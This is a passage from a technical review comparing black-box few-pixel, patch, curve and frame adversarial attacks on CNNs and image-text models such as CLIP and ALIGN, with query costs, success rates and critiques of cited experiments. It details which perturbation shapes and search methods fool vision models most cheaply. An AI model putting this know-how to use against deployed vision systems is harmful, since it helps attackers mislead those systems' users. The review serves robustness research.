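The formula follows from counting useful swaps. Call the m most damaging inputs strong and the rest weak, and suppose i of the k chosen inputs are strong. A swap adds another strong input if it removes one of the k − i weak inputs in the set, which has probability (k − i)/k, and brings in one of the m − i strong inputs outside it, which has probability (m − i)/(d − k). The average wait for such a swap is one divided by the product of these probabilities. The number of strong inputs in the set never falls, because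 the search accepts a swap only if it lowers the score, and replacing a strong input with a weak one would raise it. Adding up the waits from i = 0 to i = k − 1 gives E.

Take 100 inputs, a budget of 2, and suppose that any two of the 10 most damaging inputs are enough to change the label.

| Strong inputs already chosen | Chance that a swap adds one | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2/2) × (10/98) = 10.2% | 9.8 queries |
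| 1 | (1/2) × (9/98) = 4.6% | 21.8 queries |
| Total | | 31.6 queries |

The second strong input takes longer to find, mainly because half of all proposed swaps would now remove the first one. The proposition's upper bound here is 66 queries. Measuring every input separately takes about 100 queries, and guessing pairs at random takes about 110, since only 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs work.

If only the two most damaging inputs will do (m = k = 2), E rises to 245 queries, more than twice as many as measuring every input would take. The saving comes entirely from accepting a good solution instead of the best one. At a realistic scale, with 150,528 inputs and a budget of 150, E is about 8,400 queries if any input in the top 10% will do, but about 92,000 if it has to be in the top 1%.

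### Why the result carries over only loosely

Many networks are piecewise linear, so each image has a neighbourhood in which the network behaves exactly like a linear model. Croce and colleagues rely on this when they say that the result holds approximately for images near the original. But few-pixel attacks change colours so much that the altered image can easily fall outside this neighbourhood.

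When the effect of one pixel depends on the others, there is no fixed list of the m most damaging pixels to collect. For example, a white pixel may lower the correct class's score on its own but raise it when a black pixel is beside it. A swap that the search accepts can therefore discard a pixel that a later combination would have needed. The search can also reach a point where no single swap helps, although changing two pixels together would.

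The attack also differs from the analysis in that it has to find a colour for each pixel as well as a location, and it swaps several pixels at a time early on. The proposition doesn't specify how large m is for a real image. It also gives no estimate for patches or segments, because it assumes that any input can be exchanged for any other, which only scattered pixels allow. The proposition makes it plausible that a search can succeed with far fewer queries than there are pixels, but the evidence that this happens on real networks comes from experiments. In one experiment, l0-RS with 50 pixels needed a median of 88 queries per image on the network VGG.

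### Ranking pixels and regions first

Other searches first use queries to find out which parts of the image matter, then combine changes. Croce and Hein introduced one such search, CornerSearch, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. It sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and ranks these one-pixel changes by how far they push the image towards each wrong class. Then it draws combinations at random, mostly from the top of the ranking. With a shortlist of 100 changes, the first is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last. To change as few pixels as possible, CornerSearch starts with pairs and adds pixels until the label changes.

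Ranking pixels individually before combining them assumes that pixels that do damage alone also do damage together. But because no combination depends on the outcome of an earlier one, the search can't get stuck and can send its queries in large batches. The ranking takes eight queries per pixel, so a large image needs many queries.

GreedyPixel, by Wang and colleagues, also tries eight colour changes per pixel, but it keeps the best one before moving on to the next pixel. It therefore tests each pixel on an image that already contains the earlier changes, while CornerSearch tests them all on the original. The attacker orders the pixels using gradients from a substitute network, so the attack requires more than access to the target's scores. After enough passes, no change to a single pixel helps. Wang and colleagues say that this comes close to the best possible solution in practice, but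 the attack can still miss changes that only work in pairs.

Wang and colleagues also criticise attacks that change whole blocks of pixels, because such attacks can't produce every possible perturbation even with unlimited queries. When queries are limited, though, searching a smaller, better-chosen set of perturbations may succeed more often.

*SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) narrows the search by dividing the image into superpixels, which are irregular regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The content of the image determines their outlines. The attack changes every pixel in a region by the same amount, so the attacker chooses among regions instead of 50,176 pixels. To find the important regions, it hides random sets of them and records how confident the model remains. It then changes the most important ones first.

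SPARC needed only 72 queries on average for an untargeted attack on Inception-V3, a convolutional network. This isn't comparable with the query counts for few-pixel attacks, because SPARC limits the total size of the change, not the number of pixels it alters. Its untargeted changes had an average Euclidean length of 2.6. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning two or three pixels from black to white produces a change of about the same length, but SPARC can spread that amount over large parts of the image.

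### Shrinking a perturbation that already works

In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Williams and Li use an evolutionary search for scattered pixels that continues after it first succeeds. Their attack, SA-MOO, ranks a candidate perturbation that changes the label above one that doesn't. If neither changes the label, the one with the lower loss ranks higher, and if both do, the one with the smaller Euclidean length ranks higher. Each colour channel either keeps its original value or goes to its minimum or maximum, so a smaller perturbation tends to leave more pixels untouched. On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the attack started with 150 pixels and ended with an average of 131.

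SA-MOO's population has only two members, against 300 for Botocan and colleagues. Williams and Li also ran the attack without crossover, and its performance did not change. Performance depended instead on how many pixels the mutation replaced, and they had adapted that mutation from Sparse-RS. SA-MOO is therefore close to a random search with a different rule for comparing candidates.

The searches differ greatly in the number of queries they use per image.

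| Search | Shape | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution (Botocan and colleagues) | Scattered pixels, or one segment, diagonal or patch | Up to 30,000 |
| Sparse-RS (Croce and colleagues) | Scattered pixels, one patch or a frame | Up to 10,000 untargeted; up to 50,000 (patch, frame) or 100,000 (scattered) targeted |
| CornerSearch (Croce and Hein) | Scattered pixels | Over 17,000 on CIFAR-10 and about 600,000 on ImageNet, in untargeted tests by Croce and colleagues |
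| SA-MOO (Williams and Li) | Scattered pixels | 1,000 on CIFAR-10, 5,000 on ImageNet |
| GreedyPixel (Wang and colleagues) | Scattered pixels | 8,192 per pass on CIFAR-10, which would be 401,408 at 224 × 224 |
| SPARC (Ho and colleagues) | Superpixels | 72 untargeted and 1,614 targeted, on average |

### One shape, several success rates

The search method can change an attack's success rate as much as the shape of the perturbation. Croce and colleagues attacked VGG with patches of 20 by 20 pixels and 10,000 queries per image. Patch-RS succeeded on 87.8% of the images, while an attack that estimated gradients from queries succeeded on 55.1%. Patch-RS made one location step for every four colour steps, and changing this to nine location steps for every colour step lowered its rate to 76.8%. In the experiment by Botocan and colleagues, 16-pixel patches changed ALIGN's label for 99% of the images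 with differential evolution and 85% with blind guessing.

Chance affects the success rate much less, at least for l0-RS. When Croce and colleagues ran it ten times with different random numbers, the standard deviation of the success rate was at most 0.7 percentage points. Repeating a search therefore doesn't show what a better search would have found.

A measured success rate thus depends on the search method and query budget as well as the shape. If patches beat scattered pixels with differential evolution and 30,000 queries, another search method could reverse the order. One remedy would be to add the best patch found for each image to the starting population of the scattered-pixel search. Selection always keeps the best candidate, so scattered pixels would then succeed on every image where patches do, though this would require the queries for both searches.

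## Which shape succeeds most often with the same few pixels?

Botocan and colleagues kept the search method, the query budget and the number of pixels fixed and varied only the shape. Scattered pixels succeeded most often on CLIP, GroupViT, ResNet-50 and VAN-base. Patches succeeded most often on ALIGN, where 16-pixel patches changed the label of 99 out of 100 images. On AltCLIP, scattered pixels succeeded most often with 4 and 9 pixels, and patches did slightly better with 16.

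### The experiment

Of the four image-text models, only ALIGN has a convolutional image network. CLIP (ViT-B/32), AltCLIP and GroupViT use vision transformers. AltCLIP's is larger than CLIP's, and GroupViT merges its tokens into groups as it processes them. The two ordinary classifiers, ResNet-50 and VAN-base (Visual Attention Network), are both convolutional, but some of VAN-base's kernels have gaps between the positions they cover.

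The image-text models chose among 1,000 captions, one for each ImageNet label. Botocan and colleagues attacked 100 images per model with all six arrangements: scattered pixels, row segments, column segments, two kinds of diagonal and patches. They tested each arrangement at 4, 9 and 16 pixels, with and without a target label, for a total of 36 attacks per image, and repeated all of them with blind guessing. At 30,000 queries per attack, the whole experiment could have taken almost 1.3 billion queries, which may be why they used so few images.

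Botocan and colleagues changed each image after resizing and cropping, just before it entered the network, so that differences in preprocessing would not affect the results. They also released their code. They posted the preprint in July 2024, and its record lists no journal or conference. They have not revised it since, so several slips in the numbers remain.

### Success rates with a target label

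Botocan and colleagues show most of their success rates only in plots. The table lists the targeted rates they state in the text, as percentages of the 100 images.

| Model | Shape | 4 pixels | 9 pixels | 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | Patch | 58 | 71 | 74 |
| ALIGN | Scattered | 57 | 64 | not stated |
| AltCLIP | Scattered | 35 | 46 | slightly below patch |
| AltCLIP | Patch | below scattered | below scattered | almost 50 |
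| CLIP | Scattered | 50 | not stated | 68 |
| CLIP | Patch | 33 | not stated | 50 |
| GroupViT | Scattered | over 55 | over 55 | over 55 |
| GroupViT | Patch | at most 47 | at most 47 | at most 47 |
| GroupViT | Row segment | not stated | not stated | 45 |
| ResNet-50 | Scattered | at most 45 | at most 45 | at most 45 |
| VAN-base | Scattered | at most 25 | at most 25 | at most 25 |

On ALIGN, patches and scattered pixels succeed almost equally often at 4 pixels. The text gives their rates as 58 and 57 in one sentence and as 57 and 56 in the next, but the patch leads by one image either way. Its lead is seven images at 9 pixels. Both rates then rise at a similar pace up to 16 pixels, which would put scattered pixels at about 67 there.

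Botocan and colleagues later make two slips that don't affect which shape succeeds most often. They describe the patch's gains on ALIGN as about 10 points and then 4, but the rates they state imply 13 and then 3. They also write "from 4 to 6 pixels" where they must mean 4 to 9.

On CLIP the gap is much wider and reversed, with scattered pixels leading patches by 17 points at 4 pixels and 18 at 16. On AltCLIP, the success rate for scattered pixels hardly rises between 9 and 16 pixels, so the rate for patches catches up. The paper's main findings still list scattered pixels as the best attack on AltCLIP in every scenario.

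Blind guessing does surprisingly well on GroupViT. With 16 scattered pixels, it is two percentage points ahead of the evolutionary search for row segments. Its success rate would therefore be about 47%, equal to the highest that evolutionary search achieves with patches. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that at least two or three of the evolutionary attacks beat every baseline in every setting.

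### How hard were the targets?

Botocan and colleagues don't say how they chose the target labels, and their targeted success rates are suspiciously high. On ResNet-50, changing 16 scattered pixels produced the target label on up to 45% of the images, and blind guessing came within about ten percentage points of that. Blind changes to 16 pixels should almost never produce a target chosen at random from the 999 wrong labels. Gupta and colleagues quote a rate of only 10.8% on ResNet-50 for much larger patches, covering 1% of the image or about 500 pixels, with random targets and 10,000 queries.

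The targets were therefore probably easy, such as the model's second choice for each image. This would also explain why the targeted rates on ResNet-50 and VAN-base are only about five points below the untargeted ones. The shapes can still be compared with each other if they all had the same targets, but the absolute rates aren't comparable with those of attacks that used random targets.

### Rows, columns and diagonals

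Segments and diagonals usually did worse than both scattered pixels and patches, and on AltCLIP they were 10 to 25 points behind. The order among these thin shapes varied by model. On CLIP the row segment came third overall, two points ahead of the column segment at 16 pixels. It was also the most successful thin shape on GroupViT, but the least successful on AltCLIP.

Botocan and colleagues report a gap of "approximately 0.7" between the success rates of row segments and the best blind attack on AltCLIP. They probably meant 0.07, since no attack on that model reached a success rate of 0.5.

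The choice of shape mattered much less on the two ordinary classifiers. Scattered pixels and patches were about five points ahead of the other shapes on ResNet-50 and less than two points ahead on VAN-base. With segments and diagonals, the evolutionary search did little better than blind guessing on either model.

### Success rates without a target

Success rates were higher for untargeted attacks on all models, but by different amounts. The paper gives only one untargeted rate for a leading shape, the 99% for patches on ALIGN. The other rates in the last column are estimates, made by adding the average increase to the targeted rate.

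| Model | Average increase (points) | Leading shape at 16 pixels | Its untargeted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | about 25 | Patch | 99% |
| AltCLIP | about 15 | Patch, narrowly | about 65% |
| CLIP | about 10 | Scattered | about 78% |
| GroupViT | about 10 | Scattered | over 65% |
| ResNet-50 | about 5 | Scattered | about 50% at most |
| VAN-base | about 5 | Scattered | about 30% at most |

On ALIGN, blind guessing with 16-pixel patches reached a success rate of 85%, which put it third, behind the evolutionary searches for patches and scattered pixels. It beat the evolutionary searches for row segments, column segments and diagonals, although they had the same number of pixels and queries.

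### Existing solutions and findable solutions

A success rate depends on whether a successful perturbation of the given shape exists for an image and on how easily the search finds it. On ALIGN, every patch is also a permitted scattered set, so at least 99 of the 100 images have an untargeted scattered solution, but the evolutionary search over scattered pixels found solutions for fewer. In the targeted attack with 9 pixels, patches broke 71 images and scattered pixels broke 64, so the scattered search missed existing solutions on at least seven.

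The patch's lead on ALIGN therefore can't mean that the network withstands scattered pixels better. It means that this search found patches more easily.

It is harder to interpret why scattered pixels succeeded more often on CLIP. For some of the images where only scattered pixels succeeded, there may be no patch that works, or the search may have missed one that does. The success rates are consistent with either explanation.

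### What blind guessing reveals

Blind guessing makes it possible to estimate how common successful perturbations are. Suppose a share q of all random perturbations of a given shape would change an image's label. After 30,000 independent guesses, the chance of at least one success is

> 1 − (1 − q)^30,000

| Share of random perturbations that work | Chance of success within 30,000 guesses |
|---|---|
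| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% |

Blind guessing with patches succeeded on 85% of the images on ALIGN. So on roughly four fifths of the images or more, at least one in 100,000 random 4 by 4 patches changes the label. If more than about a fifth of the images fell below that rate, the expected success rate would be under 85%, even if blind guessing always succeeded on the rest. Botocan and colleagues draw the random positions and colours in a way that favours extreme colours.

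Blind guessing also gives the fairest comparison of shapes in the experiment, because it has no settings that could favour one shape. Its success rate depends only on how common solutions are for each shape.

The results differ between models. In the targeted attack on ALIGN, blind patches succeeded nearly as often as evolutionary attacks with the other contiguous shapes, while all other blind attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time. So on ALIGN, a larger share of patches than of scattered pixel sets succeed. The reverse is true on GroupViT, where blind attacks with 16 scattered pixels succeeded about ten percentage points more often than those with 16-pixel patches.

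On AltCLIP, blind patches were usually three to five points ahead of the next best blind attack, but the evolutionary search did better with scattered pixels when changing 4 or 9 pixels. If those small leads are real, successful patches are more common on AltCLIP than successful perturbations of other shapes, but the evolutionary search makes more progress with scattered pixels. How easy a solution is to find depends on the search method as well as on how common solutions are, and a method that builds on partial successes can find very rare ones.

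*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a simple model in which this difference is extreme. An image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful. The attacker may change 20 pixels, and at least 10 of them must be helpful. Choosing all 20 at random succeeds at most once in about 70 million attempts. Swapping one pixel at a time, and keeping only the swaps that lower the margin of the correct class, takes about 300 steps on average, even though the same sets of pixels count as solutions.

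Like the linear model of Croce and colleagues, this model assumes that the effects of pixels add up, which seems reasonable for single swaps. On the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in the same paper, the effect of a swap was close to the sum of the effects of removing one pixel and adding the other, with correlations between 0.95 and 1.00. When the paper had the search accept every swap instead of only improvements, the attack's failure rate rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

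A search that swaps single pixels might therefore find many of the scattered solutions that differential evolution missed on ALIGN. Running one on the same 100 images would show how much of the patch's lead comes from differential evolution.

### What 100 images can settle

For a success rate near 50%, the standard error of five points gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. The margin is smaller for rates near 0% or 100%. The interval is about 95% to almost 100% for the 99% on ALIGN, and about 77% to 91% for the 85% with blind patches. These intervals don't overlap, so the evolutionary search clearly improved on blind guessing there.

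Comparisons between shapes can be more precise, because they use the same images. Only the images on which two shapes have different outcomes provide information about which shape is better. Botocan and colleagues don't report how many there were, and the answer can depend on it. Take the seven-image lead of patches on ALIGN at 9 pixels:

| Broken only by patches | Broken only by scattered pixels | Chance of a split this uneven if both shapes were equally good |
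|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 11 | 4 | 12% |

The lead is fairly convincing in the first case and could easily be luck in the second. The 18-point lead of scattered pixels on CLIP is less likely to be luck. Even if the two shapes had fooled the model on sets of images that overlapped as little as possible, a lead that large would arise by chance only 6% of the time, and with any realistic overlap the probability would be far lower.

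On VAN-base, patches were less than two points ahead of the segments and diagonals, so the order of the contiguous shapes is almost no evidence that one works better than another. On AltCLIP, the patch's lead at 16 pixels seems to amount to a few images, so it is weak evidence that patches overtake scattered pixels as the number of perturbed pixels grows.

Comparisons between models are less precise because each model was tested on different images, so the results can't be paired. The best targeted attack with 16 pixels succeeds on 74% of images for ALIGN and 68% for CLIP, but this 6-point difference is within the margin of error of about 13 points.

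### Are image-text models easier to attack?

Botocan and colleagues conclude that image-text models are more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers and suspect that the difference in training is responsible. The table follows their ranking of the six models, from most to least robust.

| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Best targeted rate at 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN-base | ImageNet labels | 80.2% | at most 25% |
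| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 80.9% | at most 45% |
| AltCLIP | Images with captions | 69.9% | almost 50% |
| GroupViT | Images with captions | 31.9% | over 55% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 56.0% | 68% |
| ALIGN | Images with captions | 54.4% | 74% |

VAN-base is clearly harder to attack than CLIP or ALIGN, but the gap of about 5 points between AltCLIP and ResNet-50 is within the margin of error of about 14 points. The order of GroupViT and CLIP also depends on how many pixels the attack can change. At 4 pixels, scattered perturbations succeeded more often on GroupViT (over 55%) than on CLIP (50%), although Botocan and colleagues rank GroupViT as more robust.

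The image-text models also differ from the classifiers in accuracy. A less accurate model may give the correct label only a narrow lead on many of the images it gets right, and a narrow lead is easier to overturn. The models rank fairly similarly by accuracy and by robustness (the rank correlation is 0.77), though six models are too few to support a firm conclusion. GroupViT is the main exception, with by far the lowest accuracy but a middling rank for robustness.

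Drawing only correctly classified images doesn't remove the problem, because GroupViT's 100 images come from the easiest third of the test set for that model, while ResNet-50's come from the easiest four fifths. A better comparison would use images that all six models classify correctly, matched by the size of the correct label's lead. Isolating the effect of training would require training the same image network twice, once on labels and once on captions.

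A second general claim, that convolutional image networks are more vulnerable than vision transformers, has even less support. ALIGN is the only image-text model that supports it, and the two hardest models to attack, ResNet-50 and VAN-base, are also convolutional. Patches weren't the most successful shape against either of them, so ALIGN's weakness to patches isn't a general property of convolutional networks.

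### Later experiments at larger budgets

Nobody seems to have repeated this black-box comparison on image-text models in 2025 or 2026. The closest extension is *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which attacks a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer. The attack is white-box and changes 1,532 pixels of a 384 by 384 image, about 1% of the area. Each colour value can move by at most a quarter of its range, so the result looks more like a faint drawing than a few bright dots.

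Hu and colleagues changed only the pixels on two lines that cross to form an X, in the same position on every image. With equal numbers of pixels, the X had a higher untargeted success rate than six other shapes. They then compared the X with an attack that could change pixels anywhere and used the network's gradients to choose the 1,532 most influential positions. Both attacks used the same 300 photographs and 100 optimisation steps.

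| | Freely chosen pixels | X shape | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 94.4% | 83.4% | 11.0 points | 7.8 to 14.4 |
| Untargeted | 94.8% | 86.8% | 8.0 points | 5.0 to 11.1 |

The intervals are narrow because Hu and colleagues compared the two attacks image by image. They also repeated both attacks with three random seeds and treated the repetitions as further measurements of the same 300 images rather than as 900 separate ones. The advantage of free placement on a vision transformer agrees with the results for CLIP and GroupViT. But the X stays in one place while the positions of the free pixels vary with the content of each image, so some of the difference may come from position rather than shape. A movable X would more closely match the segments and patches of Botocan and colleagues.

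Gupta and colleagues compared three black-box attacks on ordinary classifiers: their own, which builds a perturbation from many thin strokes; one that uses several irregular patches; and Patch-RS, which uses random search to find a single square patch. In a rerun on ResNet-50 with 500 images, 10,000 queries and perturbations covering about 2% of the image, the strokes succeeded on 98.4% of the images, the irregular patches on 95.8% and the single patch on 92.4%. Perturbations that can spread across the image did better than a single block on this convolutional network too, as scattered pixels did in the 16-pixel experiment.

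Two per cent of a 224 by 224 image is about 1,000 pixels, over 60 times the largest budget Botocan and colleagues used. The areas were also not strictly equal. The stroke attack stops adding strokes once the average coverage over a batch of images passes the threshold, so it can cover more than 2% of an individual image.

The three attacks also differ in how they search, which can affect their success. After Gupta and colleagues' attack has finished adding strokes, it replaces them one at a time and keeps the replacements that help. At a threshold of 1%, this second stage raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6%. The 20.6-point gain is more than three times the 6-point gap between strokes and the single patch in the rerun at 2%, though some of the gain must come from the extra queries that the second stage uses.

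## How many pixels does each shape need?

The number of pixels a shape needs is the smallest number that reaches a chosen success rate. Few studies measure this directly. Most test a shape with only one or two pixel counts, so the number has to be estimated from a few results. On ResNet-50, for example, 50 scattered pixels succeed about as often as a frame of 1,776 pixels and more often than a patch of 400. These counts are upper limits, since a better search might reach the same success rate with fewer pixels.

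### From one pixel to thirty

Su and colleagues ran their one-pixel attack on two CIFAR-10 test sets, the original and a larger one from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions.

| Network | Original, untargeted | Original, targeted | Kaggle, untargeted | Kaggle, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 22.6% | 3.6% | 68.7% | 19.8% |
| Network in Network | 35.2% | 4.9% | 72.9% | 23.2% |
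| VGG16 | 31.4% | 6.0% | 63.5% | 17.1% |

The first success rate in the paper's abstract, 68.36%, is the average of the untargeted rates on the Kaggle set. That set contains blurred, rotated and noisy copies of images, and the attack also ran on images that the networks had already misclassified. The rates on the original images, all of which the networks classified correctly, are better for comparison with later work.

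Altering one pixel changed the label that AlexNet, an early CNN, gave to 16.04% of 150 ImageNet images. AlexNet labelled only 57% of the unaltered images correctly.

Attacks succeed much more often when they can change a few more pixels. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.7% to 86.5% and doubled the targeted rate to 40.6%. Changing five pixels on Network in Network gave an untargeted rate of 86.3% and a targeted rate of 44.0%. Because the two networks differ, comparing these results doesn't show whether the fourth and fifth pixels help.

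Changing about 30 pixels, or 3% of the image, is enough to make a classifier mislabel almost any CIFAR-10 image. Su and colleagues list success rates for the earlier attack by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan of 97.9% on Network in Network with 33 pixels and 98.0% on VGG with 30. That attack uses a different search method from the one-pixel attack, so the number of pixels may not account for the whole increase in success.

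### Fifty scattered pixels on ImageNet

Croce and colleagues show most clearly how success grows with the pixel budget. They attacked VGG and ResNet-50 with the pixel-swapping random search described earlier, using three budgets of scattered pixels and up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Scattered pixels | Share of image | VGG: success | VGG: median queries | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: median queries |
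|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10% | 97.4% | 86 | 94.6% | 166 |
| 100 | 0.20% | 99.8% | 43 | 99.7% | 74 |
| 150 | 0.30% | 100% | 26 | 100% | 49 |

On ResNet-50, increasing the number of pixels from 50 to 100 cuts the attack's failure rate from 5.4% to 0.3% and halves the median number of queries. The single run in the paper's main comparison gives very similar results, with a 100% success rate on VGG at 150 pixels and a median of 25 queries.

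The success rate must fall steeply below 50 pixels. Botocan and colleagues perturbed 16 scattered pixels and changed ResNet-50's label for at most about half the images, although their evolutionary search could account for part of the difference.

The paper by Croce and colleagues also reports results for 50 pixels, with a robust error of 98.2% on VGG and 95.8% on ResNet-50. This means that 9 of the 500 test images stayed correctly classified on VGG and 21 on ResNet-50. The networks had classified about 379 and 389 images correctly before the attack, so the success rates are 97.6% and 94.6%. These are close to the robust error because so few images stayed correctly classified.

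When the attacker could change 50 colour values instead of 50 whole pixels, robust error was five to seven points lower, at 92.8% on VGG and 88.8% on ResNet-50. The attacker could still spread the changes over up to 50 pixels, so changing enough pixels seems to matter more than recolouring each one completely.

### A patch of 400 pixels

With the same two networks and query limit, a 20 by 20 patch (400 pixels, or 0.8% of the image) succeeded on 87.8% of the images for VGG and 79.5% for ResNet-50. Changing 50 scattered pixels, an eighth as many, succeeded more often on both networks.

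This comparison is the best evidence that attacks using scattered pixels need to change fewer pixels, because one team ran both attacks with random search, extreme colours and the same loss. The result also wasn't guaranteed in advance, since the nesting argument doesn't apply when comparing 50 pixels with 400.

The two experiments still differ after converting robust error into success rate. The patch search sets 1,200 colour values, while the scattered search sets 150. The samples may also differ. The scattered results cover only the correctly classified images among 500, whereas the patch experiment is described only as attacking 500 images. If those 500 included misclassified images that counted as successes, the true patch success rates would be lower and the gap wider.

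Croce and colleagues tested only one patch size in untargeted attacks, so their experiment doesn't show how large a patch would have to be to match 50 scattered pixels. In the rerun by Gupta and colleagues, the same attack reached 92.4% on ResNet-50 with a patch of roughly 1,000 pixels, slightly below the 94.6% for 50 scattered pixels, although the images were different. With this search, a single square patch seems to need roughly twenty times as many pixels on ResNet-50. Gupta and colleagues caution that their main table takes the results of competing attacks from the literature, so the rerun is the safer source.

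### How much the black-box search misses

Croce and colleagues also tested attacks that use gradients, either estimated from queries or computed directly with white-box access. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks. The white-box rates for scattered pixels were converted from robust errors of 87.0% and 81.2%.

| Network and search | 50 scattered pixels | 150 scattered pixels | 400-pixel patch |
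|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, random search | 97.6% | 100% | 87.8% |
| VGG, estimated gradients | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| VGG, white-box gradients | about 83% | not reported | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50, random search | 94.6% | 100% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, estimated gradients | 38.0% | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50, white-box gradients | about 76% | not reported | 82.2% |

With either kind of gradient attack, the 400-pixel patch does better than 50 scattered pixels. This is expected because gradients help little in choosing positions. But 150 scattered pixels do better than the patch when both attacks use estimated gradients.

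The white-box rates also show that the black-box search misses many successful patches. On VGG, at least 98.3% of the images have a successful patch, but random search found one for only 87.8%. On ResNet-50 the difference is less than three percentage points, but random search may have missed patches on more images than that, because the white-box attack can miss them too.

The best success rate for each shape, by any method, is a fairer measure of how effective that shape can be. On VGG these rates are nearly equal, at 97.6% for 50 scattered pixels and 98.3% for the patch. On ResNet-50 they are 94.6% and 82.2%. The claim that scattered attacks need to change fewer pixels therefore still holds on both networks, but the factor of eight is uncertain on VGG, where a white-box attacker might have reached nearly the same rate with a much smaller patch.

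### Larger budgets for chosen labels

Targeted attacks need more pixels whatever the shape. For these attacks, Croce and colleagues chose a random target class for each image and raised both the pixel budgets and the query limits.

| Shape | Pixels | Share of image | Query limit | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 150 | 0.30% | 100,000 | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| 40 × 40 patch | 1,600 | 3.2% | 50,000 | 72.7% | 55.6% |
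| Three-pixel frame | 2,652 | 5.3% | 50,000 | 65.7% | 88.0% |

The scattered attack was allowed twice as many queries as the others, but this can't explain its lead. After 20,000 queries it had already succeeded on about 90% of images against VGG and 80% against ResNet-50. The patch, with more than ten times as many pixels, did not reach those rates in 50,000 queries.

White-box patches of the same size produced the target label on 99.4% of the images on VGG and 94.8% on ResNet-50. The black-box search therefore failed to find a working patch that existed for at least 27% of the images on VGG and 39% on ResNet-50, far more than in the untargeted case. Targeted patches have low success rates largely because working ones are hard to find. For scattered pixels, the white-box attack again did worse than random search, succeeding on 62.8% of the images on VGG and 67.8% on ResNet-50.

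### Frames around the edge

A frame can't move towards the object in the picture, so it may need many pixels. In untargeted attacks by Croce and colleagues, a frame two pixels wide, which covers 1,776 pixels or 3.5% of the image, succeeded on 90.2% of the images on VGG and 94.0% on ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, the frame did about as well as 50 scattered pixels but changed about 35 times as many.

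White-box frames succeeded on every image, in both targeted and untargeted attacks, so for these images and networks a narrow border was enough for an attacker who could compute gradients.

Whether a frame or a patch is more successful can depend on the network. With 66% more pixels than the targeted patch, the targeted frame had a success rate 32 points higher on ResNet-50 but 7 points lower on VGG. The patch was more successful on VGG than on ResNet-50, while the opposite was true of the frame. A pixel requirement measured on one convolutional network may therefore be a poor guide to the requirement on another.

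### One perturbation for every image

An attacker may also want a single patch that works on any image, which Croce and colleagues call a universal patch. They designed theirs on batches of 30 training images, with ten different target labels, and then pasted it at 100 random positions on each of 500 new images.

Reusing one perturbation across images is much harder than tailoring it to each image. On ResNet-50, a universal patch of 50 by 50 pixels (5% of the image) produced the target label in only 30.4% of cases, while tailored patches of 40 by 40 pixels reached 55.6%. The universal patch reached 70.8% on VGG. Universal frames six pixels wide, which have 5,232 pixels, reached 55.5% on VGG and 65.3% on ResNet-50.

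The universal patch's success varied widely between target labels, which an average would not show. On ResNet-50, the patch succeeded 92.5% of the time when the target was "digital clock" and never when it was "colobus", a kind of monkey. On VGG, the rate for "colobus" was 80.1%. The number of pixels a universal patch needs would therefore mean little unless the target and the network were also given.

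### About 400 pixels as a block, as curves or as loose dots

The scratches used by Giulivi and colleagues are a middle case between a compact patch and fully scattered pixels. Each scratch is a connected curve, but several scratches can lie in different parts of the image. In their experiments on ResNet-50, they varied the number of curves while keeping the total limit at about 400 pixels. Many curves were shorter than allowed, so the table also gives the average number of pixels changed.

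| Arrangement | Pixels changed on average | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One 20 × 20 patch | 400 | 79.5% |
| One curve | 187 | 89.6% |
| Two curves | 280 | 96.6% |
| Three curves | 332 | 97.9% |
| Four curves | 360 | 97.9% |
| Five curves | 373 | 97.9% |
| Any 400 pixels | 400 | 99.9% |

A single curve of one colour did better than the patch while using fewer than half as many pixels, so a patch is probably not the connected shape that needs the fewest pixels on ResNet-50.

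However, Croce and colleagues found the patch by random search, while Giulivi and colleagues found the three curves with an evolutionary method called neuro-genetic optimisation. When Giulivi and colleagues used random search for the curves instead, their success rate fell from 97.9% to 83.6%, only four points above the patch's rate. Most of the 18-point gap in the table could therefore come from the search method.

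Several curves work better than one, but it is hard to say whether this is because they are spread out or because they contain more pixels. Three curves changed 78% more pixels on average than one. Beyond three curves, the success rate stayed at 97.9%, which leaves little room to detect a further advantage.

Restricting the curves' colours also lowered success, to 87.7% when each of the three curves had to use a colour already in the image and to 92.4% when they had to be shades of grey. An attacker who wants less conspicuous colours would probably have to change more pixels to succeed as often.

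In a separate test, Giulivi and colleagues confined the attack to the surface of a traffic sign. They retrained a ResNet-50 on 58 types of sign and attacked just over 100 photographs. Three curves fooled the network every time, and a 20 by 20 patch fooled it 97.5% of the time. Both succeeded so often that the test gives little indication of how many pixels either shape needed.

### Fifty pixels in a single curve

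One curve succeeded on 55.8% of the images with a limit of 50 pixels and on 89.6% with a limit of 400. Giulivi and colleagues also ran the scattered attack from Sparse-RS with 50 pixels, and it succeeded on 83.9%.

That is almost 11 points below the 94.6% that Croce and colleagues report for the same attack, budget and type of network. The rerun also needed more queries, with a median of 906 on successful images compared with 135 in the original experiments. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which could come from different settings, model weights or images. Even with the lower figure, scattered pixels lead the curve by 28 points.

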